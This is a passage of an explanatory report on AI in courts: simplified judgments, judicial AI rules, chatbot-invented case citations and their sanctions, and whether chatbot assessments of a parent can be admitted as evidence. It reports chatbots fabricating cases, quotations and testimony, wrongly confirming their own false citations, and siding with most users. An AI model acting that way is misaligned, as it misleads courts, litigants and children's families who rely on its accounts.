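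The versions appear together, so anyone can compare them. The judge found that one of the parents had caused the injuries but could not tell which, and she was satisfied that the injuries "were not deliberately inflicted". The bullet version lists "That the injury was done on purpose" among the things the judge did not find. This is accurate, and close to a sentence elsewhere in the full judgment, but it is weaker than her finding, which clears both parents of deliberate harm. A reader of the bullet point could think the question was still open.

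A parent whose child may be adopted would care about that difference. It could also matter later, because the case was heading to a hearing about the child's future, and a busy professional might quote the bullet point instead of the judgment. The parents' lawyers could then turn back a few pages and correct it.

Hesford intended the summaries for the parents and the intermediaries, specialists who help vulnerable people communicate in court. Legal Futures' *Court simplifies ruling for parents with learning difficulties in AI first* reports that the learning-disability charity Mencap welcomed them. The alternative for these parents was a long legal document that they could not read, so a slightly weaker bullet point seems worth accepting.

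### The English judges' position statement

On 9 October 2026 the judges of England and Wales published rules for their own use of AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judges' decisions. AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, Scottish Legal News' *England* reports. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains accountable for it.

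Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. These restrictions protect confidential family papers, but they also prevent judges from using the tools to look up whether a cited case exists. Pilots have tested summaries, transcription, redaction and chronologies, and how much human checking they need.

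The assessment of evidence may be the hardest part of judging to keep AI out of. A summary of 300 pages of witness statements leaves things out, and the omissions can affect whom the judge believes, much as with the Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews. Hesford avoided this problem by using the tool only after she had made her findings. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, who issued the statement, says he also waits until a judgment is finished before giving it to Copilot. He asks it to find internal inconsistencies, and calls this "remarkably effective".

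The statement covers AI tools that judges use or that others use on their behalf. It does not cover the therapist's letter in the custody example, which the judge would read as a document signed by a qualified person. The judges' separate guidance lists signs of AI authorship in material from the parties, but a single borrowed phrase in an otherwise ordinary letter would show none of them, so the judge would have to ask the therapist how she knew what she wrote.

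## Invented legal authorities and the sanctions for them

Courts have developed a fairly detailed scale of sanctions for invented legal authorities because anyone can look up a judgment. They have almost nothing comparable for invented descriptions of people, because judges struggle to test a borrowed phrase about a parent.

The first widely reported case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The passenger's lawyers had a limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to find precedents, and their filing cited at least six judgments that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and handed in copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June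 2023. Castel also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, stressing how they behaved after others questioned the cases.

### How an invented citation reaches a court

An American case citation consists of two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number and a year. A model can easily learn that pattern, but the numbers for each case are arbitrary, so it can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. The cases ChatGPT invented in *Mata* included *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a real but unrelated 2008 case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical*. The model may have recombined parts of names from its training data, although the resemblance doesn't prove it.

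Some people file invented law without having asked a chatbot for a case. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief and did not check the citations afterwards. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the opponents found fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in 2026. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

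Specialised legal research tools reduce the risk by searching real judgments before the model writes, but they do not remove it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in such tools, though newer versions may do better. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes a criminal appeal, *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, warned that the risk persists even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

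The person filing the document could still catch the mistake, but a made-up case name looks like a real one, and a chatbot asked to check its own citation may wrongly confirm it. One New York litigant told a court that, without a lawyer, he had no access to specialised legal resources. That excuse is weaker than it was. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup page run by the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, and a companion service for developers that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones.

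The lookup shows only that a case exists, so a real case cited for a point it doesn't support will pass. The only reliable check is to read the judgment. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a quick skim may not expose the error, because the case often concerns a related area of law.

Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule covers self-represented litigants as well as lawyers. Judge Castel applied it in *Mata* when he wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Lawyers also owe the court competence and honesty, and can breach these duties by filing an unchecked citation even if they don't mean to deceive anyone.

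### What the Charlotin database counts

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a judge or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and Charlotin calls including them a judgement call. He does not try to list every fake citation.

| Date | Decisions listed worldwide |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
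| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Judges wrote about 90 per cent of the first 712 decisions in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The fall in new cases during 2026, which Charlotin credits largely to better models, may be smaller than it looks. The total grew by about 1,620 between the first and last dates in the table, but the quarterly figures in Robert's profile of Charlotin add up to 1,390 cases for 2026. The difference suggests that he often finds decisions months after judges write them. If so, the counts for the latest quarters will keep growing.

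The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 decisions listed in October. Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers, with one entry in both groups. In Britain, Lee provisionally classified 100 entries and attributed 64 per cent to people without lawyers and 18 per cent to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. These shares do not show which group makes more mistakes per filing, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group submits. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026.

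Family disputes are probably under-represented in these counts. UNC Law Library reports that in June 2026 about 720 of the American decisions came from federal courts and 340 from state courts. But people file the vast majority of American cases in state courts, which also decide custody. Federal filings are easier to search because one system holds them. Only 3 per cent of Lee's entries come from the Family Court, while 24 per cent come from employment tribunals, which publish their judgments online.

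The database is also weak evidence about particular products. By Vaquill's count, Charlotin's entries for American lawyers name a tool in only 117 of 587 cases, and the most common label for the rest is "Implied". ChatGPT is named most often, but products sold to lawyers also appear.

Of 50 decisions dated between 9 and 23 January 2026 in Charlotin's database, 47 involved at least one fabricated case. Ten involved false quotations, and 16 misdescribed a real case, often alongside an invented one. Only two involved fabricated or falsely quoted exhibits or submissions from the dispute itself. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found a similar pattern in the database's entries up to mid-December 2025. Fabricated citations were the most common problem, and misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common.

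The rarer entries come closer to assessments of people. In *Berg v. United Airlines*, a Colorado federal court struck out a self-represented passenger's filings that contained invented cases and what appeared to be an AI-generated medical report, according to Charlotin. In *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton*, a California judge ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over an invented case and a false quotation from an exhibit or submission. The New Mexico Supreme Court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The invented testimony could have misled the judges about the facts of the case as well as the law.

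### From a warning to losing the case

The most common response is a warning, which courts gave in 21 of those 50 January decisions, sometimes with another measure. In one, a Texas appeal court could find almost none of the cases cited in a self-represented litigant's brief, but it decided the appeal on its merits and cautioned the litigant about AI tools.

The table gives examples of the heavier measures, roughly in order of severity.

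| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Training | A Georgia appeal court ordered a lawyer to take extra legal education and send its opinion to the client |
| Refusal of costs | An Israeli court denied a winning party its legal costs |
| Public explanation | A Florida federal judge imposed $7,000 in costs and told a lawyer to speak to lawyers or law students about the experience |
| Fine | The Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers a total of $30,000 in March 2026 |
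| Fine and opponent's fees | The total in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* reached about $110,000 |
| Referral to a regulator | Britain's Upper Tribunal referred an immigration lawyer in *Munir* |
| Suspension from practice | The Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from its own cases for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche* |
| Loss of the case | A New York federal judge entered judgment against the defendant in *Flycatcher* |

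The Oregon sum is exceptional. Of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, 158 record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median is $3,000. These amounts mix fines with the other side's legal fees, so they don't show how severely judges meant to punish. Only 116 entries record a professional sanction.

Courts can also remove lawyers from a case. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after finding fictitious material in three filings, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). In June 2026 another judge removed lawyers from both sides of a case after discovering that both sides were using AI to argue it, according to Amir's *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (2026).

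Ending a case punishes the client, who may have known nothing about the citations. In *Flycatcher* the client lost by default because of its lawyer's conduct, much as the nurse in *Ledoux v. Outliers* lost her claim over invented references in an expert's report. A judge can justify ending a case when the false filings have damaged the whole proceeding, but the result is harsh for a client who hired a lawyer to avoid such mistakes. Suing the lawyer for negligence may be the only remedy left.

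English judges have a similar range of sanctions. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court listed public criticism, costs orders, striking out a case, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the most serious cases, referral to the police.

### What raises or lowers the penalty

How a person responds after an error is spotted often matters more than the error itself. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) describes *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), in which the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for hallucinated citations and evasive answers about them. The judges wrote that they would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made much the same point in *Lnu v. Blanche*. In Colorado, a lawyer named Crabill noticed his mistake before a hearing, did not tell the judge and then falsely blamed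 an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it.

Accepting blame can help a lawyer avoid sanctions, even one who did little wrong. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

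A partial correction can make matters worse. After the opponents complained in *Leiske*, the lawyer filed a new version that removed the quotation marks around the invented quotations but kept the false accounts of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa writes that the court spared the firm and ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. The Oregon lawyers in *Couvrette* had similarly deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them, which the judge called a cover-up.

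Repetition and volume also count against a lawyer. The *Flycatcher* lawyer cited more false cases in his response to the judge's threat of sanctions, and again in a later brief. He argued that "only" 14 of 60 cases were hallucinations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in an unapologetic lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the bar (Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

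Relying on a reputable source can excuse an error. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a California federal judge refused to sanction a lawyer who had taken a nonexistent citation from Bloomberg Law, because the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest. The Sixth Circuit's warning in *Farris* suggests that other judges may be less willing to excuse an error because it came from a well-known source.

Judges usually treat self-represented litigants more gently than they treat lawyers. In the January sample, 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants received a warning, compared with 5 of the 21 lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found the same tendency in New York's state courts. This seems fair, since lawyers, unlike parents representing themselves, are paid to know how to check the law. But the opposing party still has to spend time or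 money looking for cases that don't exist.

### Parents who cite invented cases

Family judges have to weigh that unfairness against the hardship of a parent who can't afford a lawyer and may soon lose time with a child. The Court of Appeal in England faced that problem in *D (A Child) (Recusal)* [2025] EWCA Civ 1570, where the mother who cited invented judgments was asking a judge to step aside from her case.

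The court sympathised with her for turning to AI but did not lower the standard. Every party, with or without a lawyer, must make sure that a cited case is genuine and supports the argument. A parent can check that a case is genuine by searching for the judgment free of charge on the National Archives website. Checking that it supports the argument is much harder, because the parent must read a judgment written for lawyers and recognise that, for example, a ruling on a judge's past business dealings doesn't help someone who complains about a judge's tone.

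In July 2025 Judge Bailey found that many of the authorities in an English father's written submissions, particularly those about autism, were not genuine and were apparently AI-generated. Charlotin records that she treated them as part of his poor conduct of the case and ordered him to pay £5,900 in costs. English courts seldom make one parent pay the other's costs in a dispute about children, so the order was serious. An invented ruling about autism could also do more harm than one on procedure, which wastes time, because it could influence how a judge thinks an autistic person should live or be cared for.

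In *Re A, B, C, D* [2026] EWFC 71 (B), the Family Court named the person responsible for the hallucinated material. Judges normally leave the names of children and parents out of published family judgments, so publicity has more force there than in most courts. Naming costs the other party nothing, works on someone who couldn't pay a fine, and has a lasting effect because anyone who later searches for the person may find the judgment. But naming a parent could identify the child, so it is a poor sanction for most of the people who cite invented cases in family courts.

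Removing an invented case doesn't settle the dispute. A father who cites a fake ruling on autism may still be the better person to look after the child, and a judge concerned with the child's welfare can't treat the fake citation as proof that he is a bad parent. The judge can respond to the conduct with a warning or a costs order without changing where the child lives.

### Whether sanctions work

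The surge of 2025 came despite two years of publicity after *Mata*, but people were also using AI far more. Researchers ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, it flagged 1.0 per cent of those from 2023, 3.5 per cent from 2024, 10.5 per cent from 2025 and 18.0 per cent from early 2026. It flagged one in 800 documents from before 2023, so false alarms can't explain much of the rise.

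The number of decisions about American lawyers has risen considerably faster than the share of flagged complaints, which rose by about 70 per cent. By 10 October 2026 the decisions were on course for about 465 in the year, more than double the 2025 total. The comparison is rough because complaints contain less legal argument than briefs, self-represented litigants wrote some of the complaints, and judges often rule months after the filing. The Delaware decision of November 2026, for instance, concerned a brief from the previous year. Still, the comparison gives no sign that fines made lawyers check more carefully.

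Sanctions sometimes fail to deter even the person who receives them. *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* (Melendez, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to repeat his mistake and then cited more nonexistent cases. A parent who goes to court once in a lifetime is unlikely to have read about a fine in Oregon. A warning printed on the court's form would reach that parent more easily.

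How much punishment makes sense also depends on how common the problem is. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, gives about 955 documented cases out of roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. The true rate is higher, because the 40 million include many cases with no written legal argument, and judges don't catch or mention every invention. Charlotin himself doubts that there are "that many cases, all things considered".

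Courts could randomly sample briefs filed before and after a new penalty and run the citations through a lookup tool. This would show whether people were inventing fewer cases or judges were only writing about fewer of them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a similar random check of scientific papers, which covered 111 million references, and estimates that 146,932 of those published in 2025 were hallucinated.

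### Why a person cannot be looked up

When lawyers disagree about whether a judgment exists, the judge can search for it and doesn't have to take either lawyer's word. A description of a parent or colleague usually can't be checked this way because there is nothing to search for.

| What the chatbot invented | What it takes to check |
|---|---|
| A judgment | A search lasting a minute or two |
| The point that a real judgment decided | Reading the judgment |
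| Testimony at a trial | Finding the passage in the transcript |
| A quotation from a text message | Comparing it with the phone |
| "He is controlling" | Reading the messages on both sides, questioning both people and anyone who saw them together |

Two careful judges could still disagree about whether a parent is "controlling", because the word is a judgement about many events and there is no agreed number of text messages at which it becomes true. A parent who adopts a chatbot's word for the other parent can honestly say that it is her opinion, so a judge who rejects it has no obvious reason to punish her. By contrast, a judge who finds an invented case in a brief only needs to ask how it got there.

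In a criminal case in England, a police officer investigating a serious assault uploaded the transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft Copilot and asked for a victim personal statement (VPS), which tells the court how a crime has affected someone. Bot Mutiny reports that the officer wanted "the most tear-jerking VPS to make a judge or reader weep". The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but dismissed the offender's application to challenge his four-year sentence. Without seeing the prompt, a reader could have taken the statement for the mother's own account of her distress, and no database could have shown which feelings were hers and which Copilot had supplied.

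Descriptions are easier to check when people break them into events. If the mother in the custody example writes that the father asked where she was on 11 evenings in March, he can check that count against his phone, whereas he can only deny a claim that he "monitored my movements".

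## Whether a chatbot's assessment can be admitted as evidence

A judge may be able to exclude a chatbot's opinion that a father is controlling, even though the judge can't look up whether he is. In the custody example, suppose the mother asks ChatGPT for a full report, prints it under the heading "Psychological assessment of the father" and offers it as proof that he is controlling and narcissistic, and the father objects.

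The US Federal Rules of Evidence are a convenient test for this invented exhibit because they deal with each possible objection separately. Federal courts don't decide custody, but most states have modelled their evidence rules on the federal ones.

### Relevance and authentication

Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The printout probably meets this test. In the earlier invented calculation, the verdict of a chatbot that sided with most of its users raised the probability of abuse from 30 to 36 per cent, which is enough. The father could fairly object that the printout adds little because the judge can read the messages without ChatGPT's help, but Rule 401 requires only a slight effect.

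Authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Under Rule 901, the mother needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the printout is what she says it is. If she says ChatGPT produced it on a certain evening, her own testimony is enough, since she was there.

The heading causes her more trouble, because it presents the text as a psychological assessment. Under Rule 901(b)(9), she could authenticate the result of a process by showing that the process "produces an accurate result", but she has no evidence that ChatGPT can accurately assess a man's personality from his messages. This is only one of the rule's examples, though, and some lawyers think it belongs in a different rule, because accuracy and authenticity are different questions. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a call by the law professor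 Edward Imwinkelried to remove it.

### Her words and the chatbot's words

The printout contains both the mother's prompts and ChatGPT's replies. The law firm Yanna Law, writing about criminal cases, argues that courts cannot treat the two the same way.

Rule 801's definition of hearsay covers only statements by a person, such as the mother's prompt, "He has always tried to control me." If she offers that sentence to prove how he behaved, it is hearsay, although she can make the same claim in the witness box and answer questions about it. If the father offers it against her, perhaps to show that she asked a leading question, it is not hearsay, because the rule exempts an opposing party's own statements.

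Under the wording of Rule 801, ChatGPT's reply isn't hearsay because ChatGPT is not a person. Furman (2026), who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Oddly, if a neighbour had told the mother that the father was a narcissist, the hearsay rule would normally stop her from repeating it as proof, but it would not stop her from repeating the same sentence from ChatGPT.

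Parts of the reply, such as "monitors your movements", only reword what she typed. A judge could reasonably treat those parts as her own hearsay, since otherwise anyone could avoid the hearsay rule by pasting an accusation into a chatbot.

According to law professor Jeffrey Bellin's abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. Bellin wants to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that a judge would exclude them unless a hearsay exception applied. A judge would then probably exclude the mother's printout quickly, because none of the usual exceptions fits it.

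Lawmakers designed the hearsay exceptions around people. Courts admit business records, for example, partly because staff have reasons to keep them accurately. The Haub Advocacy blog, a law school site, points out that the reliability behind such exceptions comes from human nature and behaviour, which a chatbot lacks. It also warns that treating AI output as hearsay could limit tools that businesses and the police use every day. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth argues more broadly that the rules give litigants too few ways to challenge information whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose, including the statements of absent people.

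### An opinion that no witness holds

A court is most likely to exclude the printout under the rules on opinion evidence. Rule 701 allows ordinary witnesses to give opinions based on what they perceived, so the mother may say that the father sounded furious on the phone, but not that he has a personality disorder, which takes specialised knowledge to diagnose. Rule 702 leaves such opinions to qualified experts, and the party calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

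ChatGPT's assessment would do badly on each point. It is based on 15 of 4,000 messages and one parent's account of them. No clinician interviewed the father, and the mother cannot show that ChatGPT applied a tested method.

She could reply that both rules concern witnesses' opinions, whereas she is only reporting what appeared on her screen. Furman accepts in his report that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output through someone who merely ran the program. Many judges would probably still exclude the printout, because it is in substance an expert opinion that no expert holds. But they would be relying more on the purpose of the rules than on their wording.

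Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. The father has a strong case here too, since the printout adds little to the messages and its heading makes it look like a clinician's work. But the rule works best at protecting juries, and American custody cases usually have no jury, so the judge who excludes the printout has probably read it. Appeal courts generally presume that trial judges ignore evidence they should not consider, but a judge can find it hard to forget a word like "narcissistic".

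### How the printout could still get in

A chatbot's assessment is most easily admitted when nobody objects to it. American judges mostly leave objections to the parties, and a party who doesn't object at trial usually can't raise the point on appeal. A father without a lawyer may argue that ChatGPT is wrong about him without realising that he can ask the judge to exclude its assessment.

The mother could also offer the printout to explain her own actions. Suppose she took the children to her sister's house the morning after she read it, and the father accuses her of trying to cut him off from them. The printout helps explain why she left, even if everything in it is false. The judge would then have to treat it only as evidence of what she had read, not of what the father is like.

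A third route is expert testimony. Rule 703 allows experts to rely on otherwise inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably do so. A psychologist who adopted ChatGPT's opinion would still have to defend the method, and the expert in *Weber* could not even remember his prompt. Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) reports that defendants in a California copyright case argued that a witness who prompted ChatGPT and parroted its answers was not an expert.

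Chatbot output that doesn't assess anyone is more likely to be admitted. Rule 1006 lets a party prove the content of bulky records with a summary, provided the other side can examine the originals. A mother in a custody dispute could ask ChatGPT to list the date and time of every message in which the father asked where she was, then check the list herself. The father could compare it with the messages on his phone, and the judge would find it more useful than a chatbot's diagnosis.

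### Rulings so far

The law firm Quinn Emanuel finds few reported decisions on AI-generated evidence, and those show uncertainty about how the traditional rules apply. Rulings on a chatbot's opinion of a person that a party offers directly as evidence are even harder to find. The closest examples concern fees, freedom of information and translation.

In *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education* (2024), a law firm that wanted the city to pay its fees cited ChatGPT's view of reasonable hourly rates. Judge Paul Engelmayer called this "utterly and unusually unpersuasive" and gave it no credit. In *Oakley v Information Commissioner* (2024), a British tribunal gave little weight to an AI tool's answer because it had no evidence about the tool's sources or method. The tribunal observed that an expert would have had to explain both.

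In September 2026, after a trial on contract claims, a federal magistrate judge in Florida rejected a translation of a text message by a translator who had relied on AI. Mealey's *Magistrate Judge* (2026) reports that the use of AI made the translation hearsay and that nobody could authenticate it. A court would have had reason to be wary of the translator anyway, since he had sent the original message himself. Even so, the ruling shows that a judge may apply the hearsay rule to a text that software helped to produce, although Rule 801 refers to a person's statement.

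The three decision-makers easily discounted the AI's contribution, which gives some support to the view that the existing rules are good enough. But hourly rates and translations are easier to check than a claim about a parent's character, and three cases are too few to show what family judges usually do.

### What Rule 707 would do

Furman's committee has proposed a new federal rule for AI output that a party offers without an expert. The draft, published in 2025 as Rule 707, covered machine-generated evidence that would count as expert opinion if a witness gave it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met the reliability requirements of Rule 702. The draft exempted output from simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

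The rule would have covered the mother's printout. A witness would need to be an expert to offer a psychological assessment of the father, so the mother would have to prove that ChatGPT's method was reliable. The drafters' note mentions a technician who types in a question and prints out the answer without knowing whether it is valid, which is almost exactly her position. The rule would also have covered the police officer in Bellin's example.

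Rule 707 would not have covered most of the chatbot text that reaches courts. An expert who relies on AI already has to satisfy Rule 702. A witness statement drafted by a chatbot is the evidence of whoever signed it, and so is a therapist's letter that repeats a chatbot's phrase. If a mother had left out a ChatGPT printout and written in her own statement that the father "has shown a pattern of coercive control", Rule 707 would not have applied to her. The rule would therefore have made things harder for a parent who openly relied on ChatGPT than for one who copied its conclusion without saying so.

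### The arguments over the rule

The committee received 59 comments on Rule 707 by the deadline. Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counts three that supported it outright, 27 that supported it with changes and 27 that opposed it. (The same document elsewhere mentions more than 70 comments, perhaps including the 15 on another rule that the committee published at the same time.)

The best argument for the rule is that leaving out the expert shouldn't make evidence easier to admit. An accountant who relies on an AI program has to show that it works, but a party who submits the program's answer directly to the court may only have to authenticate it. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the committee, points out that judges already apply Rule 702 to experts who use AI, as they did in *Jackson v. Nuvasive*. He sees no reason to expect more trouble when there is no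 expert.

Grimm, Grossman and colleagues (2023) gave judges step-by-step advice on such evidence in *The GPTJudge*. Grimm, a former federal judge, and Grossman later strongly supported the rule in a comment to the committee. They wrote that parties often call the wrong person to explain technical evidence. They also expected judges to require early disclosure of AI evidence, which would avoid the need for a separate hearing in every case.

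Opponents objected first to the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, commented that "machine" is so vague that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. A plaintiffs' lawyer feared the rule would lead to challenges to dashcam videos and fetal heart monitors, which courts now admit routinely. Capra replied that the rule covers only output that would be expert opinion if it came from a person, which excludes an ordinary email or recording. The revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine."

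A more serious objection is that the rule could backfire. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the foundation applauds the rule's goals but argues that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The law firm Waters Kraus Paul & Siegel similarly thought that parties would start offering AI output without an expert to support it. Capra calls this a common misconception, because the rule adds a requirement where there is now none. He is right about the text, but a rule that describes how to admit AI evidence without an expert may still give some lawyers the idea of trying.

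Plaintiffs' lawyers were also concerned about cost. Their national organisation, the American Association for Justice (2026), filed a comment and sent a witness to a public hearing. Stephen Herman, writing separately, argued that the expense of proving AI evidence reliable would violate the constitutional right to a civil jury trial. That seems a stretch, since parties already pay for experts. Cost is a problem for people with little money, but in a custody dispute it affects both sides. Without the rule, a father might have to hire a psychologist to answer a chatbot assessment that cost the mother nothing.

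Some opponents thought the rule unnecessary or premature. The US Department of Justice wrote that the rule "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the Federal Magistrate Judges Association wanted to see what problems arose first, and that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant.

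Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders already see such evidence. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but she wants judges to be able to require one when an AI tool searches those contents for patterns or infers relationships between people. The same distinction applies in a custody case, where a list of the father's messages is a copy and the label "controlling" is an inference. Few family decisions become public, so a shortage of reported rulings doesn't prove that there are few problems.

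### How the proposal stalled

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Its parent committee approved publication in June 2025. Public comment ran from August 2025 until 16 February 2026.

The committee had a revised version by its meeting on 7 May 2026. It would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The party would also have to notify the other side before trial. According to the drafters' note, if nobody can explain how an AI process reached its result, the court should usually find it unreliable unless testing shows a low error rate. ChatGPT's opinions of absent parents would be hard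 to admit under this standard, because nobody has a reliable record of who was controlling that could be used to measure its error rate.

The changes were large enough to need a second round of public comment. The committee decided against starting one and reported later in May that it would first consult technical experts and practising lawyers. It scheduled a conference for 15 October 2026 to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bellin's abstract, which appeared on the same day, says the proposal "did not survive its public comment period". That is true of the published text, but the committee had kept the revised version for further study.

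The prospects for proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, which has raised concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. Even if officials revive it, no version could take effect until at least 2029. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* put the earliest date more than three years away.

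The committee has a separate draft rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce some evidence of the fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding the draft in reserve, partly because only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could make authentication harder.

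The mother's printout is not a deepfake, because she admits that it came from ChatGPT. It would be one if she added an invented psychologist's name and signature. The draft might not have covered the false medicine-bottle photograph in *Adams v. Anderson*, because nobody established whether the mother in that case had used AI.

### Courts and tribunals with looser rules

Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would bind only federal courts. Furman told his committee that deepfakes might appear first in state courts, for example in family cases, and that states use the federal rules as a model. States could copy Rule 707, but some have already relaxed their evidence rules for family cases. Oregon, for instance, lets separating parents choose an informal trial where the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply.

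| Setting | Source of the rule | Effect on the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona family courts | Rules of Family Law Procedure, Rule 2 | Unless a parent gives notice asking for the strict evidence rules, the judge admits relevant evidence but can exclude it as unreliable or unfairly prejudicial |
| Children's cases in England and Wales | Children (Admissibility of Hearsay Evidence) Order 1993 | The hearsay rule cannot keep out evidence about a child's upbringing, maintenance or welfare |
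| Child-related cases in Australia | Family Law Act 1975, section 69ZT | The hearsay and opinion rules do not normally apply, and the judge decides how much weight to give the evidence |
| British employment tribunals | Employment Tribunal Procedure Rules 2024 | The courts' rules on admissibility do not bind the tribunal |
| Australia's Fair Work Commission | Fair Work Act 2009, section 591 | The rules of evidence do not bind the Commission |
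| Workplace investigations | None | Whoever reads the file decides what counts |

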